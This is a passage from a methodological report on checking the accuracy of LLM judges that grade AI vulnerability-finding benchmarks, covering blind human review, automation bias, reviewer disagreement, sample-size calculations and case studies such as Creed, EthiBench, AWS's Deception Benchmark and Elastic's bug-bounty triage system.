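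A missed match lowers measured recall only if the tool got no credit for that vulnerability through another finding. Creed, the researchers' own tool, had 11 recorded misses out of 50 vulnerabilities. They traced the cause of each and found that two were the judge's mistakes. Correcting these would raise Creed's recall from 39 to 41 of 50, or from 78% to 82%. The researchers kept 39 in their results and call their recall figures a lower bound.

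The paper reports no such review of the other tools' misses, so their scores remain uncorrected. This would matter if anyone compared them with Creed's corrected score of 41. One of the two missed matches in the random sample belonged to a competing tool, so the judge was also too strict with at least one tool besides Creed. The closest competitor, which gives the same underlying model more room to reason, found 34 vulnerabilities and missed 16. If the judge was wrong about the same share of those misses as it was about Creed's, the competitor would gain about 3, for a score of 37. It would need to gain 7 to tie, so Creed probably stays ahead, though the competitor's error rate is only assumed here.

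The random sample can't settle this either, because it pooled findings from all the tools. Creed and its closest competitor produced 694 of the 912 findings, so they probably supplied about 38 of the 50 sampled. VulTrial, a tool in which several AI agents debate each finding, would have supplied about 4. A benchmark meant to rank systems needs a separate sample for each system.

Reviewers can also check recall more directly by reading every finding that a tool reported for a vulnerability it supposedly missed. If the tools reported as many findings per missed function as per other function, reviewers would read about 70 findings for Creed and about 300 for all five tools, a third of the total. Reading them all would leave no sampling error in the recall figures.

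### What reviewers should and shouldn't see

Reviewers need the full finding, the matching rule, the review form and the evidence behind the answer key, including the public description of the flaw, the fix and the surrounding code. They shouldn't see the judge's verdict or explanation, the name of the system that wrote the finding, or each other's answers.

Reviewers can infer the automated grader's verdict from how the material is prepared. If accepted findings arrive with only the entry they matched and rejected findings arrive with the whole answer key, reviewers will soon notice. It is better to mix the two groups and supply the application's full answer key each time, so that reviewers pick the matching entry themselves. *ATOBench* (2026), a benchmark of AI penetration testers, gave each of its 450 reports a meaningless identifier and had two matchers, working in isolation, judge them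 without knowing the model, the experimental condition or the overall results. This procedure suits both human reviewers and models, although they may still recognize a system by its writing style.

People tend to agree with a verdict they can see. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, ran an experiment with 167 professional security analysts on a Microsoft product that sorts emails reported as phishing. One group saw the product's verdicts with a short rationale, and a control group worked without them. Bono had deliberately made some of the verdicts wrong.

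| Verdict shown to the first group | Made the same mistake after seeing it | Made that mistake without seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| "Not malicious", for a malicious email | 46% | 17% |
| "Malicious", for a harmless email | 54% | 48% |

The difference in the first row is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.001), but the one in the second row could easily be. Analysts examined alarms about as critically as the control group did, but were less critical when the product's verdict was "not malicious". Bono had told them that these verdicts were right 95% of the time, so some deference was reasonable. But people who audit a judge are in a similar position, because they also expect it to be mostly right and look for missed matches among the cases where it reported none.

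If reviewers of the 850 rejected findings behaved like these analysts, they would recognise about 28 of the 34 missed matches without seeing the verdicts and about 18 if they could see them. The real numbers would differ, since the analysts spent only about a minute on each email and a vulnerability report takes longer to review. Bono works for the company that sells the product, though this result is unfavourable to it.

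Studies outside security have measured how showing reviewers a model's verdicts affects the model's score. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked 410 crowdworkers to label themes in recorded conversations. The workers' majority decisions included 40% of GPT-4's labels when they had no suggestions and 81% to 87% when they could see those labels, even if they were told that the labels came from an AI. The same GPT-4 output had an F1 of 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen it.

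Experts can be swayed by a model's suggestions too, not only crowdworkers. In *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024), four policy experts assigned topics to interview transcripts. The model's precision was 44% when measured against the topics they assigned unaided, and 71% when measured against those they assigned starting from its suggestions. The experts also worked more than twice as fast with suggestions, which makes using them tempting. The study had only four experts, and assigning topics is more a matter of opinion than identifying root causes. A strict matching rule should leave less room for influence, but Bono's emails had right answers and the analysts still followed the wrong ones.

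Reviewers sometimes need the judge's explanation, for instance to find out why the judge made a mistake. They can record their own answer before opening the explanation, and only that first answer counts towards the error rate. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research showing that people rely less on an AI's recommendation when they have to decide before seeing it. The literature survey also notes that explanations can make over-reliance worse, unless checking the AI's answer is much easier than doing the task.

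If reviewers have to see the grader's verdicts, organisers can still test whether they are paying attention. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) suggests planting some wrong labels to detect the "rubber-stamp effect", its term for approving labels without checking them. Reviewers who approve most of the planted labels are not checking their work carefully enough to catch errors.

### Two reviewers, and what to do when they disagree

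Blind reviewers also make mistakes, and even a few in the rejected pile will distort the result. Of 100 sampled rejections in the example, about 4 are true matches and 96 are not. A careful reviewer who wrongly calls 2% of the non-matches a match will add about 2 false matches to the 4 real ones. Scaled up to 850 rejections, this gives an estimate of 50 missed matches instead of the true 34. If a second person reviews the same findings independently, most of these mistakes will show up as disagreements, which somebody can then resolve.

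Having two people review every finding doubles the work, but the second person can review just a sample. In *Where Did the Repair First Go Wrong?* (2026), a study of AI-written security fixes that fail unnoticed, one annotator reviewed every suspected failure and a second independently reviewed a random 60 of them. They agreed on 54, for a kappa of 0.74. Agreement on the sample shows how much to trust the first annotator, but the second review corrects mistakes only within the sample. For a spot check of 100 or 200 findings, two full reviews are usually worth the extra work.

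Evidence on how often security experts disagree is patchy, and the rate depends heavily on the question. Creed's two students, who had a strict rule and could see the fix, never disagreed. The annotators of failed repairs, who had to decide whether a defence was missing or inadequate, disagreed on one case in ten. In *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026), three reviewers checked 33 doubtful entries in a catalogue of research data and agreed 96% of the time on average. Their kappas were only 0.47 to 0.65, because nearly every answer was "keep the existing value" and chance would have produced most of the agreement. Some of the agreement may also reflect deference to the existing values.

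Disagreement between assessors is less well documented for severity. *Narratives Mislead* (2026), which tests how language models score the severity of bug reports, points out that no benchmark records how far independent assessors disagree about the same report. In its example, the bug-bounty platform Huntr rates a flaw's severity at 8.1 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rates it at 3.5. If a judge gave that flaw a 6, nobody could say how much of the difference from either score was the judge's error. A spot check of severity scores should therefore publish how much the reviewers' scores differ from each other, alongside how much the judge's score differs from theirs.

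Two reviewers who disagree can talk it over or pass the case to a third person. Discussion is quick and often reveals that one of them overlooked a line of code, but the more senior or more stubborn person may prevail. Reviewers should record their original answers before they talk, so that readers can see how much the two disagreed. ATOBench used a separate adjudicator, who also did not know which model had written the report. The matchers agreed on every question for 416 of the 450 reports, leaving 34 to settle.

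An adjudicator who sees the grader's reasoning is not an independent check on the grader. For *VICBench* (2026), a human and an AI agent each tried to identify the code change that had introduced a vulnerability, and they picked the same one in 71 of 100 cases. A second human settled the other 29 using the first human's notes and the agent's reasoning. Seeing both arguments may well have led to better answers, but if those answers were used to measure the agent's accuracy, some of the agreement would come from the agent's influence on the second human.

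A subtler version of this problem arises when the team rechecks only the cases where the reviewers and the judge differ. Every correction then moves a human answer towards the judge's, and mistakes that the reviewers and the judge share go uncorrected, so the agreement rate can only rise. The team should instead adjudicate the cases where the reviewers differ from each other, before anyone compares the answers with the judge's.

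### Who should review, and whether they need to run anything

Reviewers need more than general programming experience. In *Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings* (2026), 24 people used AI-written explanations to decide whether warnings from a code scanner were real vulnerabilities. Ten were software developers and only one was a security engineer. On average, they got 46% right with one version of the explanations and 53% with another, counting "unsure" as wrong. Leaving out the unsure answers raises this to 56% and 63%, still not far above the 50% expected from guessing. They had fifteen minutes for five findings, so specialists with more time should do much better, but a reviewer at this level would be useless for auditing a judge that is right 96% of the time.

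Research on other subjects supports the same point. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research institute RAND, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) compared automated graders with a small pilot group of non-experts on essays and biology questions. The best automated grader did as well as the non-experts, and sometimes better. When a grader that good disagrees with a non-expert, the grader is at least as likely to be right, so the disagreement can't be counted as the grader's error. Dev and colleagues urge benchmark developers to validate their graders against experts in the field.

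Even qualified reviewers need practice on the software in question. In the study of scanner warnings, participants took a median of 5.1 minutes on the first finding in a block and 1.2 minutes on the fourth, which suggests that they spent much of the early time getting to know the software. The researchers who later graded the participants' proposed fixes also practiced first. They tried their scoring guide on 15 answers, revised it, and then measured their agreement on 20 new ones, reaching a kappa of 0.79. Practice cases should come from outside the sample.

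Reviewers can usually decide whether a finding matches an entry by reading, and running an attack does not replace this. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) require every report to come with a program that crashes Windows, and they run each program on four fresh pairs of virtual machines. These runs show whether the crash happens, but a judge has to read the explanation alongside the crash records to decide whether it is correct. In tests, the judge rejected all 30 reports that paired a real crash with a wrong cause. It also correctly grouped 48 reproductions of ten known bugs, while sorting the same crashes by the functions running at the time produced 20 groups instead of ten.

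Reviewers learn more from running an attack when they can run it on the code both before and after the fix. An attack that works on the old version and fails on the repaired one is good evidence that it uses the listed flaw, although a fix that changes several functions can still leave doubt about which one was at fault. Zhang and Chen's agent runs this comparison wherever it can build both versions. Even so, 22% of its cases were still undecided after repeated attacks, and they warn that a failed attack does not show that the code is safe, because the attacker may have chosen the wrong input.

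Reproduction is therefore best kept for cases where reading leaves the facts in doubt. These are mainly findings that may be real but are missing from the answer key, and answer key entries that may describe an impossible attack. A reviewer who can't reproduce the flaw in the time available should mark it "cannot tell".

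## How many checks are needed

Having two experts review every sampled finding is expensive, so a team wants the smallest sample that will support its claim. If reviewers check 29 random decisions and find no errors, the team can say with 95% confidence that the judge is wrong less than 10% of the time. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 299 checks with no errors. Estimating the error rate, rather than just showing that it is below some limit, requires a different calculation.

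Many teams seem to pick a number without doing either calculation. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023), a survey of how researchers check labelled datasets, found that only 18% of the publications with human labels reported an error rate. The median sample was 200 items, and the confidence intervals were nearly always very wide. For example, if 10 of 200 labels are wrong, the 95% interval runs from 2.4% to 9.0%. Kim (2026) similarly argues in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* that developers of model judges rarely justify the size of the human sample.

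### When reviewers find no errors

Suppose the judge is wrong in a share p of its decisions. The chance that one randomly drawn decision is correct is 1 − p, and the chance that n of them are all correct is (1 − p)^n. If that chance is 5% or less, a clean sample would be a surprising result for a judge with error rate p, and the team can rule that rate out:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

For an error rate of 5%, 58 clean checks aren't quite enough, because 0.95^58 is 5.1%. One more brings it down to 4.8%, so the answer is 59. If the plan allows one error, the chance of finding exactly one has to be added:

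(1 − p)^n + n × p × (1 − p)^(n − 1) ≤ 0.05

| Error rate to rule out | Checks if no errors are allowed | If one is allowed | If two are allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 2% | 149 | 236 | 313 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The "rule of three" approximates the column without errors. If n checks find no errors, the highest error rate still compatible with that result is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule, for samples of more than 30, to surgeons who have performed an operation many times without a certain complication. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the calculation to tests of whether AI models produce harmful output, and also arrives at 299 trials for a rate of 1%. Kaur traces the underlying bound to a 1983 paper by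 Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

A clean sample gives much less information about how far the true rate is below the limit. Kaur calculates that it takes 458 clean trials to shift the odds between rates of 1% and 0.5% by a factor of ten. A team therefore needs far more checks to claim it has halved a small error rate than to show that the rate is small.

### Why a good judge can fail a short test

The plan that allows no errors needs the fewest checks, but it often fails judges with acceptably low error rates. The table below gives five plans for ruling out an error rate of 5%, with the chance that a judge with a true error rate of 1% passes each one.

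| Errors allowed | Checks | Chance that a judge with a 1% error rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% |
| 3 | 153 | 93% |
| 4 | 181 | 96% |

With 59 checks, a very good judge has only slightly more than a 50% chance of passing. Tripling the number of checks makes that judge almost certain to pass, while a judge with a 5% error rate still passes at most one time in 20.

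Manufacturers and military buyers have long used plans like these, called acceptance sampling, to accept or reject deliveries. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024), in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, adapted the method to batches of labelled data. The user sets four numbers: an acceptable error rate, an unacceptable error rate, the risk of rejecting a good batch, and the risk of accepting a bad one. A search then finds the smallest sample that meets these requirements. Klie and colleagues also describe double sampling, in which a batch is accepted or rejected immediately if the first sample is very good or very bad, and a second sample is taken otherwise. They report that acceptance sampling can need up to 50% fewer checks than estimating the error rate with a confidence interval.

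An acceptance plan needs fewer checks, but it only determines whether to accept or reject a judge and doesn't estimate how large the judge's error is. That may be enough for a team deciding whether to use a judge at all, but not for benchmark maintainers who need to work out how many points their scores are off.

### Fixing the plan before the first check

Suppose a team plans 59 checks, finds one error, and continues to 93 because the table allows one error in 93 checks. Either number is correct if chosen in advance, but this team has given itself two chances to pass the judge. A judge with a 5% error rate would now pass 7.5% of the time. If the team is also willing to continue to 124 checks after a second error, this rises to 9.3%, nearly double the risk the team would report.

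*Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) describes how repeating a fixed-size test as labels arrive, and stopping at the first success, makes wrong conclusions more likely. A procedure is called anytime valid if its error guarantee holds no matter when the team stops.

One such procedure keeps a running score of the evidence that the judge's error rate is acceptably low. Say the team wants to rule out an error rate of 5% or more and expects the true rate to be around 1%. The score starts at 1. Each correct decision multiplies it by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04, and each error multiplies it by 0.01/0.05, or 0.2. If the judge's error rate is 5% or more, the score doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. The team can therefore look at the score after every check and stop as soon as it reaches 20.

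| Errors so far | Checks needed, fixed plan | Checks needed, betting plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 73 |
| 1 | 93 | 113 |
| 2 | 124 | 153 |

Being able to stop at any point requires about a quarter more checks here, but a team that finds an error early can continue without invalidating the result, which it couldn't do under the fixed plan. The team still has to choose the 5% and the 1% beforehand and draw the findings in random order.

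*CELEUS* (2026) evaluates language models with scores of this kind, known as e-processes. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) handles cases that arrive one at a time. Its method randomly selects cases for a person to check, within a long-run budget for human labels, and maintains an interval that stays valid whenever the audit ends. This would suit a benchmark that grades new systems every month better than a single large check would.

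The team also has to specify in its plan which version of the judge it is testing. Arawjo (2026) warns in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* against adjusting a judge on the same cases that people use to measure its errors. Even an informal tweak to the prompt after reading a few disagreements counts as an adjustment. If the team improves the judge partway through, the earlier checks apply only to the old version, and the team needs a new sample to test the new one.

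### AWS's hundred labels

AWS's *The state of AI for security* introduces the Deception Benchmark, which tests whether models can tell vulnerable code from code that only looks vulnerable. The benchmark has 14,822 code samples, of which 9,695 count towards the score. Human reviewers checked 100 randomly drawn scored samples and found no label errors. They were checking the answer key rather than a grader, but the arithmetic is the same.

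Finding no errors in 100 checks rules out, with 95% confidence, an error rate above 2.95%, or about 3% by the shortcut. In a set of this size, roughly 285 labels could still be wrong. Statistical software may give 3.6% instead, because a standard two-sided interval splits its 5% risk equally between the lower and upper limits. When there are no errors, the lower limit is zero and its half of the risk goes unused, so the upper limit has 97.5% confidence, as GraphPad's *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero* explains.

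AWS also has a target of 1%, but a hundred labels are too few to support it. If exactly 1% of the labels were wrong, a random hundred would contain no errors 37% of the time. Reviewers would need about 299 checks without an error to rule that rate out. AWS doesn't offer the hundred labels as proof of the target, which belongs to an earlier stage of its process. In that stage, several reviewers independently re-examine every label, and AWS repeats this until they contest fewer than 3% of the scored samples. It aims for fewer than 1% to remain in dispute after human adjudication. AWS moves a disputed sample to the unscored pool instead of correcting the label.

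This process should remove many errors, but the dispute rate is different from the error rate, because a wrong label can go undisputed if the reviewers all make the same mistake. Only the final check of 100 could reveal such errors, and it is small. The 3% limit assumes that the checkers notice every wrong label they read. If they notice only four in five, the limit rises to 3.7%.

If 3% of the labels were wrong, that would barely change AWS's main finding, which is that models asked directly whether code is vulnerable flag between 41% and 99% of the safe samples. It could, however, change the ranking of the models. Claude Opus 5 has the highest accuracy at 79.3%, and GPT-5.4 comes next at 77.7%, both when asked to prove that the flaw is exploitable. The gap is about 155 samples. A wrong label on a sample where the two models disagree takes a point from one and gives it to the other, so 78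 wrong labels could account for the whole gap if they all favoured Claude Opus 5. That pattern is unlikely, but the check doesn't rule it out.

### Intervals for samples that contain errors

Most samples contain some errors, and for these the team needs an interval with a lower and an upper bound. Many textbooks give the interval as the observed error rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where a standard error is the typical distance between a sample's rate and the true one. This formula works badly for small samples and rare errors. With 2 errors in 50, it gives −1.4% to 9.4%, and with none in 50 it gives 0% to 0%, which would mean the judge is never wrong.

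The Wilson interval repairs this by turning the question around. It tries out every possible true error rate p and keeps those for which the observed rate is no more than 1.96 standard errors away, calculating the standard error from p and not from the sample:

|observed rate − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

The Clopper–Pearson interval, the "exact" calculation used earlier for the 100 rejected findings, uses binomial probabilities directly. For 2 errors in 50, it runs from 0.5% to 13.7%. A judge with a 13.7% error rate would make two or fewer errors only 2.5% of the time, and one with a 0.5% error rate would make two or more errors 2.5% of the time.

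| Errors found | Textbook formula | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 50 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 7.1% | 0% to 7.1% |
| 2 of 50 | −1.4% to 9.4% | 1.1% to 13.5% | 0.5% to 13.7% |
| 2 of 9 | −4.9% to 49.4% | 6.3% to 54.7% | 2.8% to 60.0% |
| 8 of 200 | 1.3% to 6.7% | 2.0% to 7.7% | 1.7% to 7.7% |

Wilson intervals are narrower and contain the true rate about 95% of the time on average, but less often for some rates. Clopper–Pearson intervals contain it at least 95% of the time for every rate, so they are usually wider than necessary. Arawjo simulated small evaluations and recommends Wilson for a single yes-or-no rate, and advises against bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the data, for fewer than 100 cases. Klie and colleagues prefer Clopper–Pearson because they would rather check slightly too much than too little. Clopper–Pearson is the safer choice for claiming that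 an error rate is below some limit. Sample size matters much more than the choice of interval, as the table shows.

The third row is close to the case of Creed's judge, which missed two of an estimated nine true matches in the random sample. Although reviewers read 50 findings, the judge's miss rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 60%.

### Separate sample sizes for accepted and rejected findings

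The precision of an estimated error rate depends on how many of the checked cases were ones where the grader could have made that error, not on the total number of checks. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) therefore counts the truly positive and truly negative cases in its human-labelled set separately and estimates a separate rate from each group.

In the example with 1,000 findings, 34 of the 850 rejections (4%) were missed matches. If reviewers check 50 of the rejections, the chance that they find no missed matches is 0.96^50, or 13%. A team that drew such a sample might wrongly conclude that its judge misses nothing.

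Checking 50 findings from each group also limits the possible number of errors more tightly among the 150 accepted findings than among the 850 rejected ones. If all 50 sampled acceptances are correct, at most 7 of the 150 can plausibly be false matches, whereas as many as 48 missed matches could remain among the 850 rejections even if all 50 sampled rejections are correct. A team that wants an equally tight limit on missed matches has to check many more rejections.

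The formulas so far overestimate the checks needed for a small pile because they treat the supply of findings as endless. When the sample is more than about a tenth of the pile, Klie and colleagues recommend the hypergeometric distribution, which accounts for reviewers never drawing the same finding twice. For instance, ruling out 8 or more false matches among the 150 acceptances takes 55 clean checks under the earlier formula but only 46 under the hypergeometric calculation. The difference is negligible for AWS's 100 labels out of 9,695.

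### Findings from the same codebase

Errors tend to come in groups. If an answer-key entry is vaguely worded, the judge may wrongly reject every finding that matches it, and if a codebase is unusual, the judge may misgrade many of the findings from it. Five checks on one codebase are then less informative than one check on each of five codebases.

The sample-size calculations above hold even when errors are bunched together, provided that reviewers draw individual findings at random from the full set and the team makes claims only about that set. They no longer hold if reviewers first pick codebases and then check several findings in each, or if the team wants to extend the result to codebases outside the benchmark.

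The usual correction divides the number of checks by the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives for groups of equal size as

design effect = 1 + ρ × (B − 1)

Here B is the number of checks per group, and ρ is the correlation between errors within a group. ρ is 0 if errors are no more alike within a codebase than across codebases, and 1 if the judge grades the findings in each codebase either all correctly or all incorrectly. With five findings from each of 60 codebases and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 0.3 × 4 = 2.2, so the 300 checks are worth about 136 independent ones. If the 300 checks find no errors, they support an error rate below roughly 2.2%, not the 1% in the first table.

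| How reviewers spread 300 checks (correlation 0.3) | Equivalent independent checks |
|---|---|
| 1 finding from each of 300 codebases | 300 |
| 2 from each of 150 | 231 |
| 5 from each of 60 | 136 |
| 20 from each of 15 | 45 |

A correlation of 0.3 is a plausible assumption. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people AI models mention in their answers, put each of 120 prompts to its models 20 times and measured a correlation of 0.258 within prompts. Its 2,400 answers therefore gave only as much information as 407 independent ones. Even small correlations matter when groups are large. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared pairs of models on an exam benchmark with about 859 questions per subject. The typical correlation within a subject was only 0.001, but it still gave a design effect of 1.9, and for one pair the design effect was 31.5. Neither study concerns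 vulnerability reports, so a team would have to measure the correlation in its own pilot.

Measuring how the judge does on new codebases requires checks from a fair number of codebases. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) points out that standard corrections understate the uncertainty when there are few groups, and that a benchmark drawn from 2 to 10 sources has very few. With such a benchmark, the team can't learn how the judge does on new codebases by adding checks within the same ones, however many it adds.

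Asking the judge the same question repeatedly doesn't help much either. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten verdicts from one model on the same item gave as much information as one to two independent verdicts, because a model that misreads an item once usually misreads it again.

### Fewer checks when only the score matters

So far, the aim has been to learn the judge's error rates. A team may care only about the share of findings that truly match, and then the judge's verdicts on unchecked findings save some work. In Kim's design, the judge rates all N findings, people rate a random n of them, and the human ratings correct the judge's total. The number of human ratings that would be equally informative without a judge is

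n / (1 − ρ² × (1 − n/N))

where ρ² is now the squared correlation between the judge's ratings and the human ones. Arawjo uses the same formula, and Kim's version of it rearranges to this one.

In the 1,000-finding example, the squared correlation (ρ²) is 0.74. If people check 200 findings drawn at random from the 1,000, the corrected estimate is about as precise as one from 488 human ratings alone. Kim shows that however many findings the judge rates, people still have to rate at least a share 1 − ρ² of the number they would need without the judge, which is about a quarter here.

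Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels for each condition that a study compares, with a hard minimum of 15. These numbers keep the correction stable, but they don't show that a judge is accurate. Arawjo writes that 100% agreement on 30 samples "raises more questions than it answers". Even with that result, the judge's error rate could still be as high as 9.5%.

Kim also recommends more human ratings where the judge is less reliable. With two groups of 500 cases and squared correlations of 0.8 and 0.3, the smallest sample that matches 200 human ratings has 33 cases from the first group and 61 from the second. Varying the sampling rate this way, rather than using the same rate for both groups, saves up to 12.9% when the groups differ greatly and only around 2% when they differ moderately. It is hardly worth doing for a first spot check, since the team doesn't yet know the correlations.

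### A plan for the 1,000 findings

Suppose a team wants to estimate how many of the 150 acceptances are false matches and how many of the 850 rejections are missed matches. It assumes an error rate of about 4% in each group, based on a small pilot with other findings.

If one reviewer needs half an hour per finding, two independent reviewers need a combined hour. Contrast Security also assumed half an hour per finding when it estimated that triaging 3,560 findings from an AI scanner would cost $128,000 in labour, according to SC Media's *AI security’s cost bottleneck isn’t tokens*. Contrast sells security products and has a reason to make triage look expensive, but half an hour is not much time to read a finding, the answer key and the code around the flaw.

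The table shows what the team can learn from the hours it spends checking rejected reports, if the sample contains errors at the expected rate. The ranges are Clopper–Pearson intervals multiplied by 850.

| Rejections checked | Missed matches found | 95% range for the whole pile | Reviewer hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 4 to 117 | 50 |
| 100 | 4 | 9 to 84 | 100 |
| 200 | 8 | 15 to 66 | 200 |
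| 300 | 12 | 18 to 58 | 300 |
| 850 | 34 | exactly 34 | 850 |

Going from 100 to 200 checks narrows the range by 24 findings, but going from 200 to 300 narrows it by only 11 more, so the team settles on 200. Because 200 is almost a quarter of the pile, the hypergeometric calculation gives a somewhat narrower range, from about 17 to 61 findings.

The team checks 100 of the 150 accepted findings. If 4 of those 100 are false matches, the full set of 150 contains between 4 and 11. Reading the other 50 would remove the remaining uncertainty but take 50 more hours. If the team had those hours, it might prefer to use them on rejections, where the range is much wider.

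Reviewing the 300 findings takes 300 hours. If the reviewers disagree on one in ten, as the annotators of failed repairs did, and an adjudicator needs half an hour to settle each disagreement, that adds 15 hours. The total of 315 hours is about four weeks of full-time work for two people, or $23,000 at the salary Contrast assumed. Reviewing all 1,000 findings the same way would take 1,050 hours.

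These numbers measure the judge's performance on this set of findings. To estimate how the judge would do on other software, the team would have to allow for clustering by codebase. Suppose the 200 rejections came from 40 codebases, five from each, with a correlation of 0.3 within each codebase. They would be equivalent to about 91 independent checks, and the interval for the rate of missed matches would widen from 1.7%–7.7% to roughly 1.2%–10.9%. Narrowing it would take fewer extra checks if the added findings came from new codebases rather than the same 40.

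## Error rates that published checks have found

The plan for the 1,000 findings assumed that about 4% of the judge's acceptances and 4% of its rejections are wrong. Published checks have found error rates from under 1% to well over 50%. Some of this spread comes from real differences between graders, but much of it comes from how researchers chose their cases and which decisions they counted.

*SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) grades programs that AI agents write to trigger known bugs in browser engines and the Linux kernel. Elastic's *Agents vs. agents* describes how the software company uses an AI system to triage vulnerability reports from outside researchers. *eyeballvul* (Chauvin, 2024) compared an early model judge with three security specialists. The table lists these with the checks of EthiBench, EVMbench, ATOBench and Creed. Most intervals are Clopper–Pearson intervals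 calculated from the published counts, but the one for Creed uses the estimated number of true matches in its sample.

| Check | What the grader decided | Cases | Reviewers blind to the verdict? | Errors found | 95% interval | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conde and colleagues (EthiBench) | Does the finding match the key? | 25 true and 25 false findings, picked by hand | Not stated | About 1 of 25 true findings mislabelled, 0 of 25 false ones | 0.1% to 20% of true findings, if the 25 are typical | Accuracy on new findings |
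| Elastic | Is the report valid? | 764 past reports, selection not described | In effect, because they decided first | 15% disagreement, direction not given | 13% to 18% | Accuracy on reports not used for tuning |
| Peng and colleagues (EVMbench) | Does the report contain the known vulnerability? | 120 altered reports of each kind | No human reviewers | GPT-5 accepted 3 of 120 wrong reports and rejected 0 of 120 valid ones | 0.5% to 7.1%, and 0% to 3.0% | Accuracy on reports from real agents |
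| Lee and colleagues (SEC-bench Pro) | Does the crash come from the target bug? | Every acceptance, and every rejected program that crashed | Not stated | 4 of 455 credited successes false, 13 of 464 real ones missed | None needed for a full review | Mistakes the reviewers shared with the judge |
| *ATOBench* | Does the report establish the vulnerability? | All 450 reports | Two model matchers, blind to each other | Matchers disagreed on 34 | None, since disagreement is not an error rate | Mistakes both matchers made |
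| Chauvin (eyeballvul) | Does the finding match the key? | 100 random findings | Apparently | Between 4 of 9 and 11 of 16 matches missed | 14% to 79% for 4 of 9 | Which specialist was right |
| Creed | Does the finding match the key? | 50 random findings | Yes | 2 matches missed, no false matches | About 3% to 60% of matches missed | Miss rate for each tool |

Only Chauvin and the Creed researchers gave human reviewers a random sample of findings, and their intervals are too wide to rule out much. The very low error rates come from other designs, each with its own reason for caution.

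### Choosing a judge and testing it on the same 50 findings

EthiBench's judge model compares every finding with every answer-key entry, so Conde and colleagues wanted a cheap one. They tested four small models, DeepSeek 3.1, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT 5.4 Mini and Haiku 4.5, on findings from the experiments that security researchers had already triaged. The team selected 25 findings that matched the answer key and 25 that did not, and each model graded all 50 three times. GPT 5.4 Mini graded about one finding wrong per run, and the team chose it as the judge.

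GPT 5.4 Mini made one error in 50, or 2%, but it would probably do worse on new findings. Suppose all four models are equally good and each is wrong on 4% of findings. Each would average two errors in 50, but if their errors are independent, the lowest of the four error counts would average only 0.7. A team that picked the model with the lowest count and reported its result would, on average, claim an error rate of about 1.4% when the true rate is 4%.

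The real bias may be smaller than that. Models tend to misjudge the same difficult findings, which leaves less room for luck, and a model that is far better than the rest will win without it. The results can't show how much of GPT 5.4 Mini's lead was luck. Running each model three times adds little information, since a judge tends to repeat its errors. The team could have gotten an unbiased figure by using these 50 findings to choose the judge and then testing only the winner on a fresh set.

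The test also left out a common difficulty, real duplicates, because the 25 true findings chosen for it matched 25 different entries. Duplicates are frequent in the benchmark itself, especially from Claude Code, the system with the best overall results.

GPT 5.4 Mini's one error was a true finding labelled as a duplicate. EthiBench applies this label when the judge matches a finding to an entry but another finding gets the credit. No two of the true findings belonged to the same entry, so the judge must have matched at least one finding to the wrong entry. Each application has at least 20 entries, so the 50 findings required at least 1,000 yes-or-no answers, one for each pair of finding and entry. The test counts a wrong answer only if it changes a finding's final label, so the 2% error rate for findings is weak evidence of the error rate for pairs.

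### Tuning a grader on past reports

Elastic's bug bounty programme, which pays outside researchers to report vulnerabilities in its products, received more than 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026. A typical report takes a senior engineer 30 to 60 minutes. Elastic's system has Claude analyse each report in eight stages, then challenges the analysis in a separate review. The system decides whether a report is valid rather than whether it matches an answer key, but checking its decisions raises the same problems.

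Elastic says the system agreed with its engineers on 85% of 764 reports with known outcomes. To reach that figure, the company first ran the system on a sample of 300 past reports. Its engineers examined every disagreement, wrote rules to prevent similar ones, and ran the system again. Five rounds raised accuracy on the sample from 75% to 84%. Elastic then ran the system on its entire history of 3,317 reports, adjusted the thresholds for different types of vulnerability, and added examples from past reports to the instructions.

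Elastic doesn't explain how it chose the 764 reports or claim to have kept them out of the tuning. It tuned the rules on its full history, which probably included the 764. If so, some of the agreement comes from rules that engineers wrote after seeing those reports. Under one rule, the system treats certain actions by third-party security tools as intended behaviour. The report that prompted this rule is now easy to grade, but a new report about another product feature may not be. Elastic calls the 85% retrospective and says that performance on new reports "is the number that matters".

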